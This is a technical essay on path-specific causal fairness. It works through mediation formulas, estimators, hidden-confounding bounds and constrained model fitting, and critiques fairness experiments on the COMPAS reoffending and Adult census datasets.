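An invented case shows why data cannot help. Half the men and half the women have children. Of the applicants without children, 90% pass the strength test, and of those with children, 10%. The firm hires exactly the childless applicants who pass, so it hires 45% of each sex. Sex has no influence on anything except, perhaps, on who has children. Now consider two populations that would both produce these data:

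- Everyone would have the same family as a man or as a woman. Then $D(1) = D(0)$, switching sex changes nothing, and the unfair effect is zero.
- Everyone who has children as a woman would have none as a man, and the reverse. The half who would be childless as men then have the test results of women with children, so only 10% of them pass. The firm would hire 5% of the population, and the unfair effect is −0.40.

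If the analyst also counts $A \to D \to M \to Y$ as unfair, as Nabi and Shpitser do, only $D(1)$ appears and the effect is zero in both populations. If there are no hidden common causes, the effect is identified if and only if the graph has no recanting witness. The direct arrow never has a recanting witness when every mediator keeps its baseline value, because no variable lies on that arrow.

### The formula for two mediators

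With Nabi and Shpitser's choice of pathways, the counterfactual is $Y(1, D(1), M(0, D(1)))$. One can compute its average much as before. First split the population by baseline features, then by the number of children each person would have as a man, then by the strength they would have as a woman with that many children:

$$\sum_{c,d,m} \mathbb{E}[Y(1,d,m) \mid D(1)=d, M(0,d)=m, c]\; p(M(0,d)=m \mid D(1)=d, c)\; p(D(1)=d \mid c)\; p(c)$$

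Because the noise terms are independent, $D(1)$ carries no information about $M(0, d)$ once $c$ is known, and neither of them carries information about $Y(1, d, m)$. One can therefore drop them from the conditions. Replacing the remaining counterfactuals with observed quantities gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,0;\pi)] = \sum_{c,d,m} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}1, d, m, c]\; p(m \mid A{=}0, d, c)\; p(d \mid A{=}1, c)\; p(c)$$

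This is an instance of the edge g-formula, which assigns a separate value to each edge, or arrow, out of $A$. Here the arrows to $Y$ and $D$ are set to 1 and the arrow to $M$ is set to 0. Setting all three to 0 gives $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$, and the difference between the two results is $\Delta_\pi$. For the earlier additive example, the formula gives the same 5.25 unfair points. Nabi and Benkeser give the general version for any number of mediators. It has one factor for each variable, evaluated at $A = 1$ if the arrow from $A$ into that variable is on an unfair pathway and at $A = 0$ otherwise.

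### Three estimators for the direct effect

The formulas use the true distribution, but an analyst has only a sample. If there are few features, each with few categories, the analyst can estimate the probabilities from simple frequencies. Zhang, Wu and Wu did this, reducing the features of the Adult census data to two categories each to keep the computation feasible. Nabi and Shpitser object that this approach cannot scale to many features, and they fit statistical models instead. These models can be wrong, even though the structural equations can have any form.

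Up to three models come into play. The outcome model $\mu(a, m, c)$ estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a, m, c]$, the mediator model estimates $p(m \mid a, c)$, and the attribute model estimates $p(a \mid c)$. The plug-in estimator puts the first two into the mediation formula and averages over the $n$ people in the sample:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sum_m \left\{\mu(1, m, c_i) - \mu(0, m, c_i)\right\} p(m \mid 0, c_i)$$

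Inverse probability weighting (IPW) does without an outcome model. It reweights the men so that their test results match the women's, and then averages the outcomes they actually had:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left( \frac{a_i\, y_i}{p(1 \mid c_i)} \cdot \frac{p(m_i \mid 0, c_i)}{p(m_i \mid 1, c_i)} - \frac{(1 - a_i)\, y_i}{p(0 \mid c_i)} \right)$$

In the hiring example, 30% of men and 60% of women fail the test, so each man who fails counts double. Each man who passes counts for 40/70, or about 0.57. The men's weighted average score is $0.3 \times 2 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.57 \times 0.7 = 0.52$, as it should be. But the weights can become very large. If only 1% of men failed the test, each man who failed would count sixty times, and the estimate would depend largely on a few people.

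The triply robust estimator, from work by Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, uses all three models. Write $\eta(c) = \sum_m \mu(1, m, c)\, p(m \mid 0, c)$ for the plug-in value at features $c$. The estimate of $\mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))]$ is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left( \frac{a_i}{p(1 \mid c_i)} \cdot \frac{p(m_i \mid 0, c_i)}{p(m_i \mid 1, c_i)} \left\{y_i - \mu(1, m_i, c_i)\right\} + \frac{1 - a_i}{p(0 \mid c_i)} \left\{\mu(1, m_i, c_i) - \eta(c_i)\right\} + \eta(c_i) \right)$$

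The first two terms correct the plug-in value for errors in the outcome model and the mediator model. We then subtract a similar estimate of $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$ from this estimate. (The last term in Nabi and Shpitser's printed formula has a plus sign but should have a minus.)

Suppose the outcome model wrongly gives every man a score of 0.5, whatever his test result. The plug-in value is then 0.50, and the first term adds the weighted average of the men's residuals, 0.02, so the total is again 0.52. Now suppose the outcome model is right, but the mediator model predicts that half of women pass the test instead of 40%. The plug-in value is then 0.55, and the second term, which uses the women's actual test results, subtracts 0.03 to give 0.52.

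| Estimator | Outcome model | Mediator model | Attribute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | must be right | must be right | not used |
| IPW | not used | must be right | must be right |
| Triply robust | any two of the three must be right | | |

The choice of estimator also affects which features the fitted model can use for new applicants.

### A simulation with a wrong outcome model

People who build predictive models usually choose the one that predicts best, which is not necessarily a correct model of the outcome. Nabi and Shpitser used a simulation to show how this can go wrong. They generated 4,000 data points with a randomly assigned attribute, two correlated baseline features, a binary mediator and an outcome that depended on several interactions between them. Their equations imply a direct effect of 3 plus half the probability that $M(0) = 1$, which comes to about 3.06. (They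 describe it as a ratio, but it is a difference in means.)

With correct attribute and mediator models, the IPW estimate was 3.01, which Nabi and Shpitser treat as the true value. The triply robust estimator gave almost the same value for every outcome model they tried. The plug-in estimator with a wrong outcome model gave 2.7. These results come from one simulated dataset and have no confidence intervals, but the theory predicts an error like the plug-in estimator's.

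They then fitted the wrong model again, this time constraining the plug-in estimate to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The fitted model met the constraint, but the triply robust estimator gave 3.07 when they used the constrained models in it. They conclude that a constraint is trustworthy only if its estimator does not rely on the model being selected.

The estimate of 3.07 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the paper's wrong outcome model, the attribute does not interact with the mediator, so the constraint changes only the outcome model and leaves the mediator model correct. The triply robust estimator then recovers the effect in the simulated data whichever outcome model it is given, so it would have returned about 3 even for a correctly specified outcome model under the same constraint. The direct effect on the fitted outcome model's output is a different quantity, and here it lies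 within ±0.5. The simulation therefore shows that a wrong outcome model biases an estimate of discrimination in the records, but not that the attribute still has a large direct effect on the constrained model's output.

### A recent case: race and oxygen readings

Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, tend to overestimate oxygen levels in dark-skinned patients. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this error affects the use of invasive ventilation in intensive care. They compared Black patients with white patients and treated age, gender and earlier illness as baseline features.

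Their graph has two groups of mediators. One, $W$, contains laboratory results and vital signs after admission. The other, $V$, contains the oximeter reading, a more accurate reading from arterial blood, and the difference between the two. Race can affect both groups, and $W$ can affect $V$. The effect they estimated is the average outcome if all patients were Black, minus the average if all were Black but their oxygen readings responded to race as if they were white. The second average is another case of the edge g-formula, with $A = 1$ on every arrow except the one into $V$:

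$$\sum_{c,w,v} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}1, w, v, c]\; p(v \mid A{=}0, w, c)\; p(w \mid A{=}1, c)\; p(c)$$

Zhang, Jung and colleagues used a robust formula similar to the triply robust one and fitted its components with XGBoost, a machine-learning method based on decision trees. The estimator's remaining error is a sum of terms, each a regression error multiplied by a weight error. Two errors of 10% therefore leave only about 1%, so flexible methods can be used even if they converge slowly. The researchers computed each patient's contribution with models fitted to other patients. They also rescaled the weights to average one, which made the estimates much less variable in their tests on simulated data.

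They applied the method to two public databases, eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States, and MIMIC-IV, from one hospital in Boston. Positive numbers mean more frequent or longer ventilation for Black patients:

| Database | Admissions | Effect on ventilation rate, percentage points (95% interval) | Effect on duration, hours (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 37,222 | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) |
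| MIMIC-IV | 4,897 | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

They conclude that oxygen readings hardly affect whether doctors ventilate a patient but do affect how long the ventilation lasts. Leaving out $W$, as earlier studies had done, could exaggerate the effect or reverse its sign.

The intervals look too narrow, however. Comparing two groups of about 2,450 patients, with half of each group on ventilation, would give an interval of roughly ±3 percentage points, whereas the reported interval for MIMIC-IV is ±0.1. A path-specific effect can be estimated more precisely than a difference in rates, but hardly thirty times more precisely. The intervals come from 500 random resamplings of the data, and they may describe the precision of the average of the 500 estimates rather than their spread. In that case the real uncertainty would be about 22 times larger, and none of the four effects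 would be distinguishable from zero.

The effect also does not isolate the device's errors, since $V$ includes the patients' true oxygen levels. Zhang, Jung and colleagues point out that the estimates would be wrong if $W$ and $V$ had a hidden common cause. That seems quite possible in intensive care, where the severity of a lung disease could affect both oxygen levels and laboratory results.

### Hidden common causes

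Suppose some applicants to the construction firm have trained for the job, which improves both their test results and their interviews, but the firm's data do not record this training. Women pass the test less often, so a woman who passes is more likely to have trained than a man who passes. Among applicants with the same test result, the women are therefore better trained on average, so comparing them with the men hides part of the firm's preference for men.

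If the hidden trait is binary, *MediPFN* (2026) derives a simple limit on this bias from a theorem by VanderWeele. The bias is at most $G \times D_{\max}$, where $G$ is the largest effect the trait could have on the outcome and $D_{\max}$ is the largest difference in how common the trait is between men and women with the same test result and baseline features. If training raises the chance of being hired by at most 0.2 and its frequency differs by at most 0.3, the bias is at most 0.06. The direct effect in the hiring example, computed as 0.16, would then lie between 0.10 and 0.22. The analyst has to guess $G$ and $D_{\max}$, and the limit does not cover hidden causes of the attribute itself.

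A hidden common cause prevents identification when it affects two variables, one of which receives the switched value of $A$ and the other the baseline value. For the direct effect, $Y$ responds to $A = 1$ and $M$ to $A = 0$, so a hidden cause of both prevents identification. In their graph for the Adult data, Nabi and Shpitser allow one hidden cause of marital status and income and another of education and job characteristics. The effect is still identified because marital status and income both receive the switched value, while education and job characteristics both receive the baseline value. The general rule is called the recanting district criterion.

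Where the effect is not identified, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden variable or finding a good proxy for it. If that is impossible, the analyst can constrain a larger set of pathways whose joint effect is identified. Suppose ambition, which the data do not record, influences both the number of children and the hiring decision. To compute the direct effect of gender, the analyst needs the rate at which people who would have $d$ children as women would be hired as men with $d$ children. The men in the data with $d$ children are a different group, perhaps with different ambitions. If the analyst also includes the pathways through children, the group needed is people who would have $d$ children as men, and the data contain them.

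This works only if the effects along all the included pathways have the same sign. If being a man raised the hiring rate by 10 points directly and lowered it by 10 points through the number of children, the joint effect would be zero and the constraint would leave the direct discrimination untouched. When the effects have the same sign, the joint effect is at least as large as the direct one, so limiting the joint effect also limits the direct one. If some of the added pathways are fair, the method also removes legitimate influence.

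The remaining option is to use bounds. Miles and colleagues derived them for mediators with any number of categories, with and without cross-world independence. Their bounds also allow for a variable that the exposure affects and that affects both the mediator and the outcome. This variable is a recanting witness if the direct effect includes every pathway that bypasses the mediator. Some of the bounds hold even if this variable and the outcome have a hidden common cause. But they still assume that the mediator and the outcome have no hidden common cause, so they do not solve the problem of the applicants' training.

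An application to HIV treatment shows how wide such bounds can be. Miles and colleagues studied 6,627 patients in Nigeria on one of two drug combinations and asked how much of the difference in treatment failure was due to patients taking one combination more reliably. The drugs' toxicity complicates the analysis because it affects how reliably patients take them. When the researchers ignored toxicity and assumed cross-world independence, they found a very small but statistically significant negative effect through adherence. When they accounted for toxicity but assumed that it did not interact with adherence, they found a significant positive effect, although a test suggested that this assumption was false. Without assuming cross-world independence, they obtained wide bounds that included zero.

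*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) recommends reporting three results for a direct effect: the point estimate, bounds that drop the assumption of cross-world independence, and bounds that also allow for unmeasured confounding. That would be a sensible standard for fairness audits too, although the widest bounds will often be compatible with discrimination in either direction.

### Cutting pathways out of the graph

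Zhang, Wu and Wu take another approach when a recanting witness blocks identification. Suppose race affects education, which affects both the loan decision and where an applicant lives, and the bank also uses the postcode. If only pathways through the postcode are unfair, education is a recanting witness. Their algorithm deletes the arrows into the decision from the postcode and from any variable that education affects through the postcode. The effect is identified in the new graph, which they use to generate fair training data.

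Nabi and Shpitser object that this is "redefining success". If the original graph is correct, conclusions from an altered graph are no longer about the real world, and there is no reason to expect them to be fair there. They add that in areas such as predicting reoffending, they would rather admit failure today and find a better method later than use a faulty correction that preserves discrimination.

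This objection seems right for recorded outcomes, since deleting an arrow on paper does not change how a bank decided in the past. It is much weaker for a model's output, because the developer can delete the arrow by not giving the model the postcode. The altered graph then correctly describes the new model, and the unfair pathway is gone whether or not anyone could measure the effect along it. The drawback, as with dropping the number of children, is that the model loses any legitimate information in the postcode.

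### How much a wrong assumption matters

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, study how far hidden causes of the protected attribute and other variables can distort the effects. A sensitivity parameter $\Gamma$ limits how much the hidden variable's distribution among people with a given attribute may differ from its distribution if an experimenter assigned the attribute. At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding, and larger values allow more. For each $\Gamma$ they calculate the largest and smallest possible effects, then train a model whose worst-case effect stays within a tolerance. Because the outcome is the model's own output, only the distribution of the mediator is uncertain.

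On synthetic data with a hidden cause, an ordinary model had a direct effect between 0.06 and 0.14. Training for fairness as if there were no hidden cause reduced this only to between 0.05 and 0.06, though that result is only suggestive because its standard deviation over five runs was 0.05. Their method reduced the effect to between 0.00 and 0.01. On data about American drug offenders, their model predicted prison sentences of similar length for white and non-white offenders. They compared it there only with the ordinary model, so the example does not show how much allowing for hidden causes contributed. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), an earlier analysis, addresses a different fairness criterion and assumes additive noise.

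Miles and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had developed a sensitivity analysis for the cross-world assumption. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) offers one for path-specific effects. The analyst specifies how strongly the counterfactuals from different worlds might depend on each other, and the method adjusts the estimate for that dependence. As with $\Gamma$, the analyst cannot determine the right value from the data.

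Errors in the graph itself are harder to summarise in one number. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares a graph drawn up with a medical expert to graphs that four algorithms learned from the records of 299 heart-failure patients. The algorithms found only 6 to 10 of the expert graph's 27 connections. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.88% with the expert graph and +3.17% with a learned one. Neither estimate was distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign may be noise from the small sample. The expert graph also contained cycles, which the theory does not allow. More worryingly, all but one of the mediators became common causes of gender and death in that learned graph, which changes what the direct effect means.

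For the larger Adult census data, Zhang, Wu and Wu used a graph that an algorithm had learned under some restrictions on the order of the variables. They found that being male raised the probability of a high income by 2.5 percentage points directly and by 17.5 points through marital status. Using a threshold of 5 points, they concluded that there was indirect but no direct discrimination. Berarducci and colleagues found direct effects of about 16 and −0.5 points with their two graphs. These results disagree partly because the graphs differ and partly because the studies prepared the data differently. Sampling error can explain very little of the disagreement, since there are tens of thousands of records, and collecting more data of the same kind would not resolve it.

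## Fitting the constrained model and predicting for new people

Once the effect can be estimated, FIO replaces the observed distribution $p$ with a fair distribution $p^*$, the closest distribution to $p$ whose mean path-specific effect lies within the bounds. Nabi and Shpitser think of $p^*$ as a hypothetical "fair world" and compute every quantity of interest from it, including predictions.

### The closest fair distribution

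They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over every combination of features and outcome. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, put the observed distribution first, so $q$ incurs the largest penalty when it gives a low probability to something that is common in the data. The fair distribution is then

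$$p^* = \arg\min_q D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_l \le \Delta_\pi(q) \le \epsilon_u$$

One can work this out for the hiring example with two test results. Let the scores be the firm's past hiring rates, let half the applicants be women, keep the pass rates fixed and set both bounds to zero. Minimising the divergence gives these rates:

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Observed hiring rate | Rate under $p^*$ |
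|---|---|---|---|
| Women who fail | 30% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Women who pass | 20% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Men who fail | 15% | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Men who pass | 35% | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Before rounding, being a man adds 0.009 for applicants who fail and subtracts 0.013 for those who pass. Since 60% of women fail, the average is $0.6 \times 0.009 - 0.4 \times 0.013 \approx 0$. The model that ignores sex and gives everyone 0.27 or 0.66 also has no direct effect, and it is almost as close to the data, with a divergence of 0.0127 versus 0.0126.

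The men who fail lose far more than anyone else. They are the smallest group, so changing their rate worsens the fit to only a few of the firm's records, but it greatly changes the direct effect because failing is common among women. Keeping the model close to the data therefore determines who gains and who loses when the effect is removed, for statistical rather than moral reasons.

### Maximum likelihood with a constraint

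An analyst has only a sample from $p$ and usually fits a model with parameters $\alpha$ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This amounts to minimising the KL divergence. In a large sample, the average log-likelihood of a model $q$ is close to

$$\sum_v p(v) \log q(v) = \sum_v p(v) \log p(v) - D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

and the first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$. Nabi and Shpitser therefore approximate $p^*$ by solving

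$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_\alpha \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}; \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_l \le g(\mathcal{D}) \le \epsilon_u$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the likelihood of the data $\mathcal{D}$ and $g$ is an estimator of the unfair effect, such as the plug-in estimator. If the unconstrained effect lies outside the bounds, the best permitted fit will usually lie on the nearer bound. In a simulation by Nabi and colleagues with a tolerance of ±0.05, all four constrained fits ended with an estimated effect of 0.05. A tolerance is therefore likely to be used in full.

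Sometimes the constraint reduces to limits on one coefficient, which standard software can handle. Suppose the outcome model is the linear regression

$$Y = w_0 + w_a A + w_m M + w_c C$$

The direct effect is then $w_a$ for every person, and the analyst only has to keep $w_a$ between the bounds. Setting both bounds to zero is the same as leaving the protected attribute out of the regression.

The other simple case has a continuous mediator with a linear model and a binary outcome with a logistic model, whose log odds are $\theta_0 + \theta_a A + \theta_m M + \theta_c C$. The direct effect on the odds-ratio scale is then approximately $\exp(\theta_a)$, so the constraint is a bound on $\theta_a$. According to *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis*, this approximation requires no unobserved confounding, no interaction between the attribute and the mediator,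 and an outcome that occurs in at most 10% of cases. According to *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator*, the estimated odds ratios have no causal interpretation if the outcome is more common, but they can still be used to test for an effect. The approximation is therefore safer for removing an effect than for reporting its size.

The general problem is harder because, as Nabi and colleagues point out, the likelihood is not usually convex and the constraint is a complicated nonlinear function of the parameters. The software may therefore stop at a poor local solution.

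Nabi and Shpitser also show how to impose the constraint on a more flexible model called BART, or Bayesian additive regression trees. A regression tree sorts people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns each group a value. BART adds up the values from many trees and uses a strong prior to keep the individual trees from having too much influence (Chipman, George and McCulloch, 2008). The program draws many sets of trees from the posterior distribution rather than looking for a single best set. It changes one tree at a time while holding the others fixed. Nabi and Shpitser modified an existing R package so that it rejects every draw in which the direct effect falls outside the bounds. By a known result about this kind of sampler, the remaining draws come from the posterior distribution restricted to models that satisfy the constraint. Rejecting draws is simple but slow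 if most draws violate the constraint.

### Why new applicants are a difficulty

The people whose outcomes the firm wants to predict come from $p$, the distribution that includes discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser compare this to covariate shift, the machine learning problem of applying a model to people who differ from those it was built for. They criticise Zhang, Wu and Wu's method because it repairs the training data but leaves new people's features unchanged.

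*Fair Inference on Outcomes* uses only the features $W$ whose distribution is the same in $p$ and $p^*$. These always include the baseline features, which none of the estimators models, and any other variable whose model the estimator does not use. The prediction for a new person is the average outcome under $p^*$ among people with the same $W$. The method therefore ignores the person's values for all other features and averages over the values they might have had.

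With the plug-in estimator, the constraint applies to the outcome model and the mediator model, so $W$ consists of the protected attribute and the baseline features. Writing $\mu^*$ for the constrained outcome model, the prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}^*[Y \mid a, c] = \sum_m \mu^*(a, m, c)\, p^*(m \mid a, c)$$

In the hiring example, use the rounded scores of 0.27 for failing and 0.66 for passing for both sexes, and leave the pass rates unchanged. (If the fit may also alter the pass rates, the women's rate rises only from 40% to about 40.2%.) Then

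$$\text{every woman:} \quad 0.6 \times 0.27 + 0.4 \times 0.66 \approx 0.43$$

$$\text{every man:} \quad 0.3 \times 0.27 + 0.7 \times 0.66 \approx 0.54$$

A woman who passed the strength test gets 0.43 and a man who failed it gets 0.54, although $p^*$ gives them 0.66 and 0.27. The firm would be scoring applicants by sex alone. If a woman changed the sex on her form, her score would rise by about 0.12, so sex directly affects the model's output even though it has no direct effect in the fair distribution.

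Nabi and Shpitser accept that their method ignores known information about new people, and consider this unavoidable because using the information as effectively as possible leads to discrimination. That defence is reasonable for features on an unfair pathway, but the feature discarded here is the test result, which the analyst has declared a legitimate requirement. The worry that new people come from the wrong distribution also barely applies in this example, since the test results have practically the same distribution in $p$ and $p^*$.

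### How the estimator determines the features

The choice of estimator determines which features the model can use to predict for new people. The IPW and triply robust estimators both use models of the attribute and the mediator, so predictions can use only the baseline features. The hiring example has no baseline features, so everyone would receive the same score.

A fourth estimator, which Nabi and colleagues call the mixed estimator, comes from Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*. For each woman in the data, it compares the outcome model's prediction for a man with her test result to its prediction for a woman with that result, and then takes a weighted average of these comparisons over the women. It uses an outcome model and an attribute model but no mediator model, so new predictions can use the test result as well as the baseline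 features, averaging only over sex. In the hiring example, applicants who pass the test get a prediction of 0.66 and those who fail get 0.27.

Nabi and colleagues compared the four estimators on simulated data with a binary attribute, a binary mediator and one baseline feature. They generated 5,000 records, hid a fifth of the outcomes and predicted them. The direct effect was 2.19 before they constrained it to lie within ±0.05. These are averages over 100 repetitions:

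| Estimator | Constrained models | Features used for prediction | KL divergence | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | none | all | 0 | 1.0 |
| Plug-in | outcome, mediator | attribute, baseline | 0.395 | 3.5 |
| Mixed | outcome, attribute | mediator, baseline | 0.240 | 2.8 |
| IPW | mediator, attribute | baseline | 0.101 | 5.0 |
| Triply robust | all three | baseline | 0.082 | 4.9 |

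The two fitted models closest to the observed data make the worst predictions. Nabi and colleagues prove that constraining a larger part of the distribution can only bring $p^*$ closer to $p$, because there are more ways to meet the constraint. But constraining each additional model removes a feature from the predictions by averaging over it. Later algorithms avoid this averaging.

The small divergence of the IPW fit is also misleading. IPW weights the outcomes that people actually had, so the fit can change the estimate only by changing the attribute and mediator models. In the hiring example, a model in which 59% of applicants are men, instead of the true 50%, brings the IPW estimate to exactly zero without changing any hiring rate. Men's hiring rate would still be 0.2 higher than women's among applicants who fail and 0.1 higher among those who pass. In the simulation, the outcome equation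 likewise implies a direct effect of at least 1.9 for any mediator model, so the 0.05 reported for IPW must be the value of the estimator, not the direct effect under the fitted distribution, which is still unfair.

The attribute still has no effect on the resulting predictions, because they depend only on baseline features, which the attribute does not influence. But the same would be true of a model fitted to the baseline features without the constraint.

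### Predicting reoffending

Nabi and Shpitser tested FIO on data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica obtained for its 2016 investigation of COMPAS. They used the Black and white defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Race was the protected attribute, prior convictions were the mediator, and age and gender were baseline features. They treated only the direct path from race to reoffending as unfair.

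"Fair Inference on Outcomes" used a mixed estimator and assumed that race was randomly assigned, so it did not need to model or constrain race. Only the outcome model, fitted with BART, was constrained, so predictions for new people could use every feature. The assumption of random assignment is questionable because the data cover people the police had arrested, and race may be associated with age among them even if it is not in the general population.

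Without a constraint, the direct effect was an odds ratio of 1.3, meaning that the odds of reoffending would be 1.3 times as high if white defendants were Black and their prior convictions stayed the same. The constrained model had to keep the odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05. The accuracy on new defendants was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 67.8% |
| Direct effect constrained | 66.4% |
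| Race dropped | 64.0% |

Nabi and Shpitser conclude that removing race, an informative feature, reduces accuracy more than constraining its effect does. But the 3.8-point drop in accuracy is surprisingly large. If race multiplied everyone's odds by 1.3, knowing it could raise accuracy by at most about 3.3 points, and only if every defendant's risk were close to 50%. Either the effect of race differs a great deal between defendants, or chance accounts for part of the drop. If the effect differs, the constrained model can keep using race as long as its positive and negative effects roughly cancel.

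The constrained and unconstrained models differ in accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, and chance could easily affect a gap that small. ProPublica's file of two-year outcomes contains 7,214 people, including those of other races. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) sets aside 20% to 30% of the data for testing and describes this as standard for research on fair classification. With a test set of that size, each accuracy has a standard error of at least one percentage point. Nabi and Shpitser report no margins of error.

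### What an odds ratio of 2.1 can mean

Nabi and Shpitser's odds ratio of 2.1 for the COMPAS score itself needs a different explanation, because the company's model does not receive race. Their constructed distribution had to match the imitation of COMPAS only after averaging over race, so the 2.1 must come from Black defendants more often having high recorded scores than other defendants of the same age and gender with the same number of prior convictions.

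ProPublica had found a similar pattern. Its article *Machine Bias* reports that Black defendants were 45% more likely to be rated as likely to commit another crime, after adjusting for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender. If 30% of comparable white defendants got such a rating, 43.5% of Black defendants would, which is an odds ratio of about 1.8. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that the analysis tested whether race was related to high scores after these adjustments, and was not meant to predict reoffending. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, then called Northpointe and now equivant, rejects the charge of racial bias.

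One possible source of the pattern is information that COMPAS uses but the causal graph leaves out. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that the questionnaire has 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents have ever been in jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that the risk score does not use the great majority of these items. The formula is secret, so outsiders cannot check which items it uses. If some of them are related to race, the "direct" arrow in Nabi and Shpitser's graph stands for every route from race to the score that bypasses prior convictions. The 2.1 would then combine several pathways, some of which people might judge fair.

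Poor adjustment for age is another possibility. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) conjectures that COMPAS depends nonlinearly on age. If Black and white defendants differ in age, an analysis that models this relationship wrongly can attribute part of the effect of age to race. This objection is more serious for regressions like ProPublica's than for BART, which can fit nonlinear relationships.

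The pattern could also come from causes that race shares with the score. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, analysed the same scores using a causal graph derived from the data and some background assumptions. In their graph, race has no effect on the score, either directly or through prior convictions. They attribute the entire gap between Black and other defendants to hidden common causes, and estimate this spurious difference at 23 to 28 percentage points. The observed gap in the share of high scores is 25 points, so the analysis mainly relabels the raw difference as spurious.

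Under FIO's criterion, a score with this graph would be perfectly fair. But Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious association can be unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output, because the algorithm may infer something like a defendant's postcode and penalise Black defendants through it. Their graph also has weaknesses. They reduced every variable to two categories, such as under and over 30 for age. The graph also shows no influence of race on a person's criminal record, which is hard to believe when policing differs between neighbourhoods.

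The odds ratio of 2.1 is good evidence that scores differ by race among defendants who are otherwise similar in these data, but calling the score discriminatory also requires a judgement about the pathways that the graph leaves out.

### Problems with the COMPAS data

The COMPAS data contain an error, which Barenstein (2019) describes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica correctly removed people it could not follow for two years if they had not reoffended, but mistakenly kept those who had. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the file and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Many researchers used the file without noticing the error.

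The error makes models look more useful than they are. In ProPublica's file, always predicting that a defendant will not reoffend is right 54.9% of the time, so the constrained model's accuracy of 66.4% seems a clear improvement. In the corrected file, the same prediction is right 63.8% of the time. Barenstein found that the accuracy of the COMPAS scores hardly changed after the correction. If the same holds for Nabi and Shpitser's models, the constrained model is less than three percentage points more accurate than always predicting no reoffending. The odds ratio of 1.3 is probably more reliable, because adding reoffenders in the same proportion to both groups doesn't change the odds ratios among otherwise similar people.

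*It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, describes problems that correcting the file would not solve. The outcome is a new arrest rather than a new offence, and the difference depends partly on where the police patrol. A model that predicts arrests less accurately could therefore predict offences better, and we can't tell from the accuracies in the experiment whether this happened. The paper also cites a former public defender in New Orleans who said that the police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, so three past arrests meant something different for a Black man than for a white one. FIO's result depends on treating the pathway through prior convictions as fair, so if the records reflect biased policing, the constrained model passes that bias on.

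Selection is also a problem, because researchers can observe new arrests only among people who were not in detention. Bao and colleagues argue that such problems make datasets of this kind a poor basis for claims about real-world fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, credits the COMPAS data with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but it also repeats the advice not to use them to demonstrate new methods, since results taken out of context can mislead the debate about criminal justice. Nabi and Shpitser published their experiment before most of this criticism appeared and presented it as an illustration.

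### Predicting income

The second experiment used the Adult census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, as a bank might do to choose reliable borrowers. Sex was the protected attribute. The unfair pathways were the direct arrow from sex to income and every route that goes first from sex to marital status. Routes that go first from sex to education, occupation, working hours or type of employer counted as fair.

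"Fair Inference on Outcomes" fitted a logistic regression for income and linear regressions for the other variables. It estimated the unfair effect by multiplying the coefficients along each unfair pathway, adding the products and taking the exponential of the sum, which gave an odds ratio of 3.16. By this estimate, a woman's odds of a high income would be more than three times as high if her sex were male and her marital status were what it would have been had she been a man. The size of this figure is doubtful because the formula is an approximation for rare outcomes, and roughly a quarter of the people in the data have a high income. Linear regression is also a crude model for categorical variables such as occupation.

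Nabi and Shpitser again required an odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Dropping sex from the model left accuracy at 82%, but that doesn't remove the effect of sex through marital status.

The constrained model's accuracy of 72% is lower than the accuracy of predicting a low income for everybody. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, the year of the survey, so that rule would be right about 76% of the time. It also satisfies the constraint perfectly, because sex has no effect on its predictions along any pathway. With 48,842 records, chance cannot explain a gap of about four points. The gap implies that most of the people for whom the constrained model predicted a high income actually had a low one.

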